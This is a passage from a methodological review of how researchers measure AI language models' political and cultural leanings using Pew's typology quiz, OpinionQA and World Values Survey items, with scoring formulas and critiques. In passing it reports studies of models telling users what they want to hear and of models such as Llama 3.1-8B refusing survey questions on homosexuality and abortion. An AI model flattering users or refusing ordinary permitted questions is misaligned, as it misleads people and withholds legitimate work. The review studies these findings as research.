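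Even with the right standard deviation, the mean is hard to interpret. Rozado leaves the quiz's results out of a calculation of how much scores varied between runs because they are categorical, which is also a reason not to average them. If a model landed in the Progressive Left half the time and among the Faith and Flag Conservatives the other half, its mean would be 5, the number of the Stressed Sideliners, a group largely disconnected from politics. Averaging also treats the steps between neighbouring groups as equal, which the clustering doesn't ensure. Counting how often each model landed in each group would have been more informative.

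Rozado's broad conclusion probably holds, because random answering cannot explain the chatbots' average of 6.23. Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)*, had a program fill in the 2021 quiz at random 300 times. About 66 per cent of the runs ended in one of the four right-leaning groups and none in the Progressive Left. On Rozado's numbering, the runs would average 4.4, a little to the right of the midpoint.

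Epstein and colleagues take their result as a sign that the quiz is biased, since they would expect a fair one to return all nine groups about equally often. But a fair typology should not be expected to do this, because random answers mix left-wing and right-wing positions and so resemble groups with mixed views far more than a group that is progressive on nearly everything. Their experiment does expose another limitation, which is that the quiz has no result for someone who fits none of the groups. All 300 sets of random answers received a label, and so would a model whose combination of views is unknown among Americans.

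Few others seem to have used the quiz on models. A table of instruments in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) lists only Rozado's study for it, and no published study appears to have given a model the 2026 version. Researchers have also used the typology to define personas, which does not measure a model's own leaning. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that tell people what they want to hear, used GPT-5 mini to condense Pew's descriptions of the nine 2021 groups into personas. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases the personas of its AI agents on the same nine groups.

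In the closest recent equivalent, *The seven segments and AI*, the research organisation More in Common gave five free chatbots its own quiz, which sorts the British public into seven segments. The quiz classified ChatGPT and Gemini as Progressive Activists, and Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as Incrementalist Left. Together these two segments contain about a third of the public. More in Common suggests that the models were trying to be inoffensive, and that the least offensive answer to a statement such as "compassion is the most crucial virtue" is left-leaning. That is plausible, but a segment label alone can't show whether a model's answers reflect a political leaning or an attempt to avoid offence.

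### Comparing answers instead of labels

Researchers can also avoid labels by asking a model Pew's survey questions and comparing its answers directly with the public's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys. It compared the answers of nine models with those of US adults as a whole and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

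They did not ask for a single answer. For each question, they read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, which gives a distribution to set beside the percentages of people who chose each answer. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the least movement along the list of answers that would turn one distribution into the other. For a question with *N* answers,

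alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

and the final score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount", one step down a list of four, scores 0.67. A model that always gives the last answer, "not at all", scores 0.

By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models were. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The scores by ideology show a lean towards liberals in text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, but not in ada, its small base model.

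| Group of US adults | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003's answers were closer to liberals' than to any other ideological group's, but ada's answers were even closer to liberals'. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to the tuned model's certainty, as text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer. Its approval of Joe Biden was also above 99 per cent. Real liberals disagree among themselves, whereas the model mostly gave their most common answer, so the researchers describe it as close to a caricature.

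A model can also score highly without expressing an opinion. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a group choose the four answers to a question. A model that always picks the group's most common answer has a *W* of 1 and scores 0.67. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all four, and so favours none, has a *W* of 0.5 and scores 0.83.

Later work suggests that this happens with real models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gave models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and randomised the order of the answers. The base models then chose almost evenly among the answers, whatever the question. Much of their apparent opinion had come from habits such as favouring the answer labelled "A". Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their findings held when they shuffled the answers, but that check cannot distinguish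 a balanced model from one that is guessing.

The researchers also told models which group to imitate. This slightly improved the match for most models, but they still represented some groups better than others. The lean also varied by subject, which a single typology label would have hidden. On religion, for example, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models. But *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a persistent gap between models' answers and the spread of human opinion. It also reports that scores on political tests change substantially with the answer format. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared newer models with 60,000 people in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, using 46 policy questions. Grok, from Elon Musk's company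 xAI, was the most conservative model family on average. But the prompt told each model to "pretend you are a U.S. voter", so the study measured how models play an American voter, which may differ from how they answer by default.

### A change of country or edition

Both the quiz and OpinionQA compare a model only with people in the United States. Some quiz questions are about the legacy of slavery in American society, the importance of a Christian culture to the country and whether the United States should be the world's only military superpower. A Brazilian may have views on all three, but Pew has no Brazilian groups, so even a translated quiz would match the answers to the nearest group of Americans. A result of "Loyal Liberals" therefore can't show whether a model is left or right of the average voter in Brazil or Germany.

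A similar problem arises over time, because public opinion moves and Pew standardises answers against the people in the latest survey. In July 2021, 47 per cent of US adults called climate change a very big problem, but by November 2025 only 36 per cent did. Applying Pew's formula to the published percentages for all adults puts that answer 0.89 standard deviations from the average in 2021 and 1.07 in 2025. A model that gave this answer in both years would look more distinctive in 2025 without having changed.

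Pew also changed the questions and group boundaries between the two editions and kept none of the 2021 names. A model with fixed views could move from Establishment Liberals to Left-Out Left, and a reader might mistake this for a change in its politics. Researchers need the model's individual answers, not just its label, to tell whether its views changed. Pew planned to release the core 2026 survey data late in the year. Researchers could use those data to measure how far a model's answers are from each group's and whether they are close to any of them.

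## The World Values Survey: its political items and how they are scored

Pew's surveys can only show how a model's answers compare with those of Americans. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries largely the same questions, so researchers can also compare a model with Brazilians or Germans. The survey doesn't give respondents a political score or label, and most of its questions are about other matters, such as family, work, health and trust. Researchers who want to measure political leaning have to pick out the relevant items and decide how to combine them.

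### Waves, samples and languages

Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded the World Values Survey in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study and was its president until 2013. Each country's team finds its own funding, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*. The teams conduct interviews in waves, roughly every five years. The two projects' combined data now cover 466 national surveys in 118 countries and territories, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

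Wave 7, officially dated 2017–2022, has answers from 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories. Americans answered in April and May 2017, but Indians did not answer until June and July 2023, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from the German data archive GESIS. The European Values Study asked many of the same questions in 36 European countries, and a joint file brings the total to 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories.

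Each national sample is meant to represent all residents aged 18 or over who live in private households, whatever their citizenship. The target is an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with under 2 million inhabitants and 1,500 in large, diverse ones. The effective sample is the size of a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, a sample of 1,200 gives the national average a margin of error of about 0.14 points. A one-point difference between a model's answer and that average is therefore much larger than the sampling error.

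The central team supplies the questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. National teams must translate it into every language that at least 15 per cent of the population speaks, and the central office and data archive check the translations before interviewing starts. The Philippine team used seven languages, but the Kenyan team used only Swahili and the Indian team only Hindi, so India's averages come entirely from people interviewed in Hindi.

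Most interviews take place face to face, but Americans answered online or by telephone, and Japanese respondents answered by post. People may be more candid about homosexuality or army rule when no interviewer is in the room, which could explain part of the difference between some countries. Interviewers must read each question exactly as written. They don't offer "don't know" as an answer, but they record it if a respondent says it unprompted.

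The questionnaire, sampling documents and anonymised answers are free to download, so anyone can check the scores researchers compute from them.

Wave 8 began in January 2024 and is not finished. The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* gives its planned period as 2024–2026. The South African team has completed its interviews, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. The British team received funding for a survey in 2026, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* from the Policy Institute at King's. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025), last updated in October 2026, mentions several countries with fieldwork under way and many others due to start in 2026 and 2027.

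The latest wave in the download menu on the World Values Survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page is wave 7. Its American data was collected in the spring of 2017, so a researcher who compares a current model with "Americans" in the published data is comparing it with Americans at that time.

### The political items

The core questionnaire for wave 7 of the World Values Survey has 290 numbered items. The table shows the items researchers are most likely to use to measure political leaning.

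| Item | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Right-wing or authoritarian end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q106, incomes | 1: make incomes more equal | 10: greater incentives for individual effort | 10 |
| Q107, ownership of business and industry | 1: more private ownership | 10: more government ownership | 1 |
| Q108, responsibility | 1: government should do more to provide for everyone | 10: people should do more to provide for themselves | 10 |
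| Q109, competition | 1: good | 10: harmful | 1 |
| Q110, hard work | 1: usually brings a better life | 10: success is more a matter of luck and connections | 1 |
| Q182, homosexuality; Q184, abortion | 1: never justifiable | 10: always justifiable | 1 |
| Q235, a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections | 1: very good | 4: very bad | 1 |
| Q240, self-placement | 1: left | 10: right | 10 |

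Unlike the propositions on the Compass, each economic item puts two opposing statements at the ends of a ten-point scale. Respondents choose a number on the scale, so people with mild views can give mild answers. The midpoint is 5.5, which isn't an option, so a respondent who picks 5 to be neutral is recorded as leaning slightly towards the first statement.

Homosexuality and abortion are on a list of 19 acts that also includes fare-dodging, divorce, euthanasia, the death penalty and terrorism. Answers about many of these acts reveal little about a person's politics. People on the left and right both disapprove of bribery, for example. The question is also about morality rather than law, so someone who considers abortion wrong but wants it to stay legal could answer 2. A researcher who reads that answer as support for a ban would be mistaken.

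Respondents separately rate five ways of governing a country: rule by a strong leader, by experts, by the army, by religious law, and by a democratic system. They can therefore call both democracy and a strong leader "very good". Other items cover immigration policy, state surveillance, and whether freedom matters more than equality or security.

### Building an economic score

The World Values Survey's website explains how to compute several measures, including the two dimensions of its cultural map and separate indices of secular and "emancipative" values. It doesn't explain how to compute a left-right or libertarian-authoritarian score, so researchers build their own. One team, for example, chose 27 statements to test models for bias.

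The simplest method is to average a few economic items after scoring them all in the same direction. To make 10 the right-wing end of every item, a researcher subtracts the answers to Q107 and Q109 from 11. The example below uses an invented respondent who wants more equal incomes and more help from the government, but also likes private business and competition.

| Item | Answer | Recoded answer |
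|---|---|---|
| Q106, incomes | 3 | 3 |
| Q107, ownership | 4 | 11 − 4 = 7 |
| Q108, responsibility | 4 | 4 |
| Q109, competition | 2 | 11 − 2 = 9 |
| Average | 3.25 | 5.75 |

The score of 5.75 is just to the right of the midpoint. Without the recoding, the average would be 3.25, and this person would look firmly left-wing even though half of the low numbers are right-wing answers.

Two of the four items run in each direction, so a habit of choosing one end of the scale does not bias the score. A respondent who answers 1 to everything scores 5.5, the same as one who answers 5 to everything. Adding the fifth economic item, on hard work, would upset this balance, and a respondent who always answers 1 would score 6.4.

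The choice of items can also move a respondent across the midpoint. Without the competition item, the person in the table scores 4.67, which is left of centre. The score is 6.2 if the researcher keeps competition and adds hard work, to which the person answers 3 (recoded to 8). Either choice is defensible. Whether hard work pays is a belief about how society works more than a view on what the government should do, but it probably influences such views. A study should list its items and report how the score changes when each is left out, so that readers can tell how much the result depends on this choice.

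The items in a scale also need to correlate with one another. If these four had an average correlation of 0.2, Cronbach's alpha would be only 0.5, far below that of the British left-right scale. Alpha could differ between countries, so a researcher would have to calculate it for each one.

Missing answers can also distort scores, because the data code "don't know" as −1 and a refusal as −2. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of household surveys, lists all 2,596 American answers on incomes as valid, with a minimum of −2. Anyone who averages that column without removing the negative codes will count people who declined to answer as extreme egalitarians.

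A social score requires one more step, because its items have scales of different lengths. The formula 1 + 3 × (answer − 1) converts the four answers about a strong leader to a scale from 1 to 10, so "fairly bad" changes from 3 to 7. The researcher can then average the result with the answers on abortion and homosexuality, with 10 as the libertarian end. To include an item on whether the death penalty is justifiable, the researcher would first need to reverse its scale.

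None of these scores has a natural zero that separates left from right. If the average were 5.0 in one country and 6.5 in another, a respondent at 5.75 would be to the right of the first country's public and to the left of the second's. The survey at least lets a researcher identify which countries' publics a model is to the left of.

### The factor analysis behind the cultural map

The survey's best-known product is a chart that Inglehart made with the political scientist Christian Welzel. It places countries on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart’s values* lists five indicators for each dimension, shown here with their question numbers in wave 7.

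| Traditional or secular-rational | Survival or self-expression |
|---|---|
| Importance of God in the respondent's life (Q164) | Happiness (Q46) |
| Whether abortion is justifiable (Q184) | Whether homosexuality is justifiable (Q182) |
| National pride (Q254) | Signing petitions (Q209) |
| Whether greater respect for authority would be good (Q45) | Whether most people can be trusted (Q57) |
| Qualities to encourage in children (Q8, Q14, Q15, Q17) | Most important national goals (Q154, Q155) |

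Two of the indicators combine several answers. The one on children is the number of qualities the respondent chose from "obedience" and "religious faith" minus the number chosen from "independence" and "determination, perseverance", so it ranges from −2 to +2. For the one on national goals, respondents choose a first and second priority from a list of four. Order and stable prices count as materialist goals, while free speech and a greater say in government decisions count as post-materialist ones.

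The analysis starts by standardising the ten indicators, as Pew does with its questions, and calculating how strongly each pair of them correlates. There are 45 pairs. From these correlations, factor analysis derives two dimensions and gives each indicator a weight on each of them, so that

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*z*₁₀,

where each *z* is a standardised answer and each *w* its weight. For a simplified example, suppose the five indicators in the left-hand column have a weight of 0.25 on the traditional/secular-rational dimension and the other five have none. A respondent whose standardised answers to the five are 1.2, 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with positive numbers on the secular side, scores 1.1. The average respondent scores 0. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

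In the economic score above, the researcher weighted every item equally. Here the correlations determine the weights, although the researchers still chose the ten indicators and the number of dimensions. QoG's entry for the traditional/secular-rational score in a Swedish data catalogue is titled *REGR factor score 1 for analysis 1*, the name a statistics program automatically gave the score. The zero point also depends on who is in the data, so running the analysis again with other countries or another wave would shift everyone's scores a little, even for people whose answers had not changed.

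The two dimensions explain more than 70 per cent of the differences between countries on the ten indicators, according to a page at KTH, a Swedish university. This figure concerns national averages, and two indicators can be strongly correlated across countries but only weakly correlated among individuals within a country. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* describes a method that produces separate maps for countries and for individual respondents. The familiar published maps are approximate because people draw them by hand, so precise comparisons should use the coordinates in the survey's spreadsheet.

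### Why the map is not another Political Compass

The World Values Survey's cultural map and the Political Compass both have two axes, but they show different things, mainly because none of the map's ten indicators is about taxes, welfare, markets or public ownership. A socialist and a free-market advocate who are both happy, secular and trusting could share a spot on the map, though they would be at opposite ends of the Compass's economic axis.

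Neither dimension corresponds to the Compass's social axis, either. Attitudes to abortion count mainly towards one dimension of the map and attitudes to homosexuality towards the other, whereas a libertarian on the Compass would be expected to be permissive about both. Happiness and trust in other people aren't political opinions, but they are included because, across countries, they tend to accompany tolerance and political participation. Several indicators concern the respondent's own life or nationality, which makes it harder to place models on the map.

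The corners are especially easy to confuse. The bottom left of the Compass represents left-wing libertarians, while the bottom left of the map represents societies that are religious and preoccupied with economic and physical security. Sweden is near the top right of the map, which is the authoritarian right's corner on the Compass.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also presents a theory that societies drift from the lower left of the map to the upper right as they become richer and better educated, and calls this drift an "emancipatory moral progression". Someone can use the coordinates without accepting that judgement. A model's position near the top right shows only that its answers resemble those of people in certain countries, not that its values are more advanced.

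### Whether the same answer means the same thing everywhere

Answers can be compared across countries only if people there understand the items in similar ways, and they probably don't for the item on left-right self-placement. In China, for example, "left" commonly suggests loyalty to Mao's legacy and a strong party, and "right" suggests liberal reform. A Chinese respondent and a Swedish respondent who both place themselves at 2 could disagree about free speech, elections and the role of the state.

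The problem also arises outside communist countries. Many cultural conservatives in Malka and colleagues' data are economically left-wing, so they have to decide whether "left" refers to their economic or their cultural views. Their usual answer may depend on which of these issues their country's parties disagree about. A model's answer also depends on how it interprets "left", and it could follow American usage even when the question is in another language.

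Items on specific subjects avoid the words "left" and "right", but they may still work differently from one country to another. Researchers often test this by assuming that

answer = *a* + *b* × trait + error,

where *b* shows how strongly the item reflects the trait and *a* is the answer to expect from a person at the zero point of the trait. Measurement invariance requires *b* to be the same in every country and, if the aim is to compare averages, *a* as well. Suppose the trait is secular values, and *a* for abortion is 5 in one country but 3.5 in another where the churches campaign on this one issue. Two people with equally secular values would then give answers 1.5 points apart, and the second country would look more traditional than it is.

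Alemán and Woods (2016) ran tests of this kind on the survey's value dimensions. The items fitted the expected dimensions poorly, and the measures were not invariant across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, the sociologist Maksim Rudnev (2016) recalls that he and a colleague had tried something similar, but the countries differed so much that the statistical models failed to reach a solution.

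Welzel and Inglehart (2015) responded in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* by rejecting the assumption that a measure is valid only if its items correlate in the same way among individuals everywhere. They did not produce better test results. They argued that patterns among national averages exist in their own right, and that a measure should be judged by whether it relates to things outside the questionnaire as theory predicts. In the paper's final version (2016), they wanted this "external linkage" to become "the prime criterion of validity".

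Rudnev was not persuaded. Welzel answered, in a reply Rudnev published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), that researchers who insist on internal coherence throw out measures that have strong and meaningful links with the outside world.

The dispute later turned to why measures fail the tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, attributed much of the failure to the use of scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country answers 1 on both homosexuality and abortion, the answers hardly vary, so the correlation between them can be low even if people there understand both items exactly as people elsewhere do.

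*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), a reply to an earlier online version, disputes both the statistics and the concepts. One objection is that Welzel and colleagues treated values as formative without justifying this choice or addressing its drawbacks, one of which is that it becomes harder to show that an index is valid. A formative measure combines items whether or not they correlate, as a cost-of-living index combines rents and food prices. In a reflective measure, the trait causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) defended the arithmetic and offered a mathematical proof of it.

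Welzel and colleagues rightly point out that, on scales with fixed ends, a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that people understood the question differently. But their argument doesn't show that people understood it the same way. Links with outside facts, such as how democratic a country is, support comparisons between national averages better than comparisons between one Swede and one Nigerian.

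This defence does little to support scores for language models, which have no system of government or birth rate to link those scores to. Comparing a model with the people of a single country avoids the dispute over invariance between countries, but it leaves open whether the items measure the same thing in models as in people.

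## Placing models among countries with World Values Survey answers

Researchers use World Values Survey answers to place models among countries in two ways. One is to compute a model's position on the cultural map, as if the model were a country, and see which countries are nearest. The other is to compare the model's answers with each country's, question by question, and average the differences. Either method can lead to a claim such as "this model resembles Finland", which readers can easily mistake for a claim about left and right.

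### A model's point on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, a study they later extended to models released up to May 2024, put the map's ten questions to five OpenAI models. Each prompt told the model to answer as "an average human being", or used one of nine variants such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". (GPT-3 got only one wording.) The researchers then ran the answers through the calculation that places countries on the map, averaged the resulting points and measured the straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories:

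*d* = √((*x*model − *x*country)² + (*y*model − *y*country)²)

If a model were at (2.0, 0.5) and a country at (−1.0, −3.5), they would be 3 units apart on one dimension and 4 on the other, so the distance would be 5.

GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00). All five models leaned towards self-expression values and were nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They differed more on the traditional/secular dimension. However, a model's position does not show which answers produced it. A model that reports less happiness than Finns but more trust in other people could have the same position as Finland.

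Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 88 countries and twelve models, five of them developed wholly or partly in China. They could place ten of the models, all in the self-expression half of the map. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. One of them, Llama 3.1-8B, did not answer under any prompt when asked whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. These are two of the most political of the ten survey questions, so a model that avoids political questions may be impossible to place on the map.

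The models' exact positions were much less certain. Making the prompt friendly or combative instead of neutral moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, about the same as the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study (2.42). Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11.

Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompt wordings) / spread between models

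A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 usable combinations, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions. But it would also be high if the models gave nearly the same answers and each varied only slightly. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank models by their coordinates, but a weaker reason to doubt that they share a lean towards self-expression.

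### The distance between two sets of answers

The map reduces each country to the average of its people's answers. Comparing whole distributions keeps more information. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey and the rest from Pew's international surveys. They tested one of Anthropic's models. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it, but they did so separately for each country.

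Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. If *p* is the model's probability for an answer, *q* the country's share and *m* the average of the two, then

distance = √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)),

where each sum runs over all the answers to the question. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and "no" 10 per cent, while a country's people split evenly. The averages are 70 per cent for "yes" and 30 per cent for "no". The two sums come to 0.168 and 0.126. Their average is 0.147, and its square root is 0.38. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.62. The researcher repeats this for every question and averages the similarities.

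This measure ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country chose "strongly agree", a model that always chose "agree" would score 0, and so would one that always chose "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein-based score that Santurkar and colleagues used would rate the first model much higher than the second, because it accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale. The choice of measure can therefore affect which country appears closest to a model.

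Durmus and colleagues found that the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also far more one-sided than the public's. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent when asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose that answer.

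Atari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year using psychological measures. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, Atari's team found that models' answers were outliers compared with those of the world's populations, and most resembled the answers of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 questions and 66 countries. They asked each model to write out a percentage for every answer, and scored these percentages with the Wasserstein-based measure. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. DeepSeek-R1 was not especially close to China, although its developer is Chinese.

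A high score with a country may only mean that the country's opinions are close to the world average. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the average of all countries' answers against each country. DeepSeek-R1 scored high with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the world average scored even higher with them, so the model's score with Chile is weak evidence of anything specifically Chilean in its answers. The model scored higher than the world average with some developed countries.

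GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave answers closest to those from the latest wave of the survey, based on 75 questions asked in each of the last three waves. The comparison covered only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the world average did, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Naming a country in the prompt can greatly change how closely a model resembles that country. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in a given country, its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71 per cent of countries and territories. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

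A model asked to answer as someone from a particular country can exaggerate that country's views. When Durmus and colleagues named no country in the prompt, their model gave a probability of 0.8 per cent to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9 per cent, but only about 31 per cent of Russians had chosen that answer.

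*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a prompt mentions the country matters. The researchers put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their study covers 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico.

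They first took each model's answer in English with no country named and measured its distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the answers of the matching group of people. They then measured the distance again with a new prompt. If it fell from 0.40 to 0.30, the gain was 0.10. A negative gain means the new prompt moved the model away from the people it was supposed to match.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
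|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from" the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| How would someone from the country answer? | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three ways of naming the country. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 in the last row is doubtful because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of those questions, while GPT-5.4 gave them to 97 per cent.

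Even GPT-5.4, which gained 0.073, was still 0.270 away from the people it was predicting. Some of that distance is unavoidable, because the model gave one answer to each question while people's answers differed. In the earlier example, where the group split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four answers, even the best single answer is 0.27 away from the group.

The prompts helped most where a country's people differ sharply from the model's usual answers, especially on religion. On questions about redistribution and the role of the state, which are the closest to an economic left-right scale, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.165 and Claude got worse by 0.037. All of these prompts except the first ask or invite a model to consider other people's views. A model that predicts Jordanians' answers well shows that it knows about Jordan, but this is no evidence of its own leaning.

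Developers can also train a model on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this with six small open models, using answers from people in 14 countries. They then told each model to answer 31 questions as a described person, such as a Chinese female teacher. Training brought the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer, on a 100-point scale, to those of real people with the same characteristics.

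But the trained models gave nearly the same answers whoever they were imitating. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between answers given by people from different countries, where 0 means the answers are always identical. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 after it.

The trained models' answers on trust in people of another nationality show how this can happen. Nearly all of the models chose "do not trust very much" every time, although 54 per cent of people said they trusted foreigners somewhat. The measure gives partial credit for answers near the right one, so an answer towards the middle of the scale is unlikely to score badly.

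### Changing the language of the prompt

Durmus and colleagues found that translating their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, its answers were closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

Liu and colleagues got a more positive result with the survey's own translations into eight languages. Using a country's language brought the models' answers closer to those of its people in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. The two results are compatible, because a model can move closer to the Chinese public and still be closer to the American public.

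Switching to the local language worked less well in the first row of the table above, where it moved three of the four models' answers slightly away from those of the people who speak it. Wedgwood and colleagues included Arabic and Hindi, which Liu and colleagues did not, and scored single answers instead of percentages. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

Language can also change how well a model imitates people. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that gives probabilities for listed answers rather than writing text. They told it to answer as various Saudis and Americans, using a 24-question survey based on Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures. The gap between its Saudi and American answers, measured along the direction of the published difference between the countries, was 87 per cent of that difference in English and 62 per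 cent in Arabic.

Political Compass results also vary by language. Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, gave the test to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 languages. Of the 28 results, 27 were in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but they were widely scattered. ChatGPT's economic score was −5.88 in Spanish and −1.50 in Czech. Changing about four typical economic answers from one extreme to the other would be enough to produce that gap.

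The exception was ChatGPT in Persian, which scored 0.25 on the economic axis and 2.26 on the social axis. The model probably agreed with nearly everything, which is a simpler explanation than that it becomes authoritarian in Persian. Answering "agree" throughout gives almost the same scores, 0.38 and 2.41. Yuksel and colleagues also report that ChatGPT's average answer in Persian was 3.00 for both personal values and religion, on a four-point scale where 3 apparently means "agree". The translation alone did not force this result, since Gemini scored −3.00 and −3.33 in Persian.

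In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of language without a questionnaire. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, producing about 74,000 passages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten from a neutral prompt. A program then calculated where the neutral passages fell between the other two sets. This "neutral point" shows which side these passages are closer to, but not whether that side is left-wing or right-wing.

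Differences related to language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and differences related to the model for 12 per cent. No language leaned the same way on every topic. For example, the neutral texts on democracy were closer to the case in favour in Arabic than in Japanese, while those on AI regulation were closer in Japanese. Systematic variation made up only 12 per cent of the total variation. Most of the rest came from differences between individual prompts within the same language and topic.

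Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the neutral points followed the values of the people who speak each language. They matched 11 of the topics with World Values Survey questions, averaged the answers by language, and found no statistically significant link for any topic. But the study could easily have missed a moderate link, because with only 16 languages a single correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and testing 11 topics raises that threshold. The study also used only one translation of each prompt, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translator's choice of words.

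### Why resembling a country is not a political leaning

None of these studies supports the inference that a model resembling Finland leans left. The cultural map can't support it because it has no economic items. A broader set of questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model may resemble a country on religion and sexual morality but not on economics, as the invented scores below illustrate.

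| | Social questions (10 = most permissive) | Economic questions (10 = most right-wing) | Distance from model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Country B | 3 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Model | 8 | 7 | |

The model is much closer to country A but to the right of both countries on economics. Such combinations are plausible because Malka and colleagues found that, in many countries, people with permissive cultural views tended to be economically right-wing.

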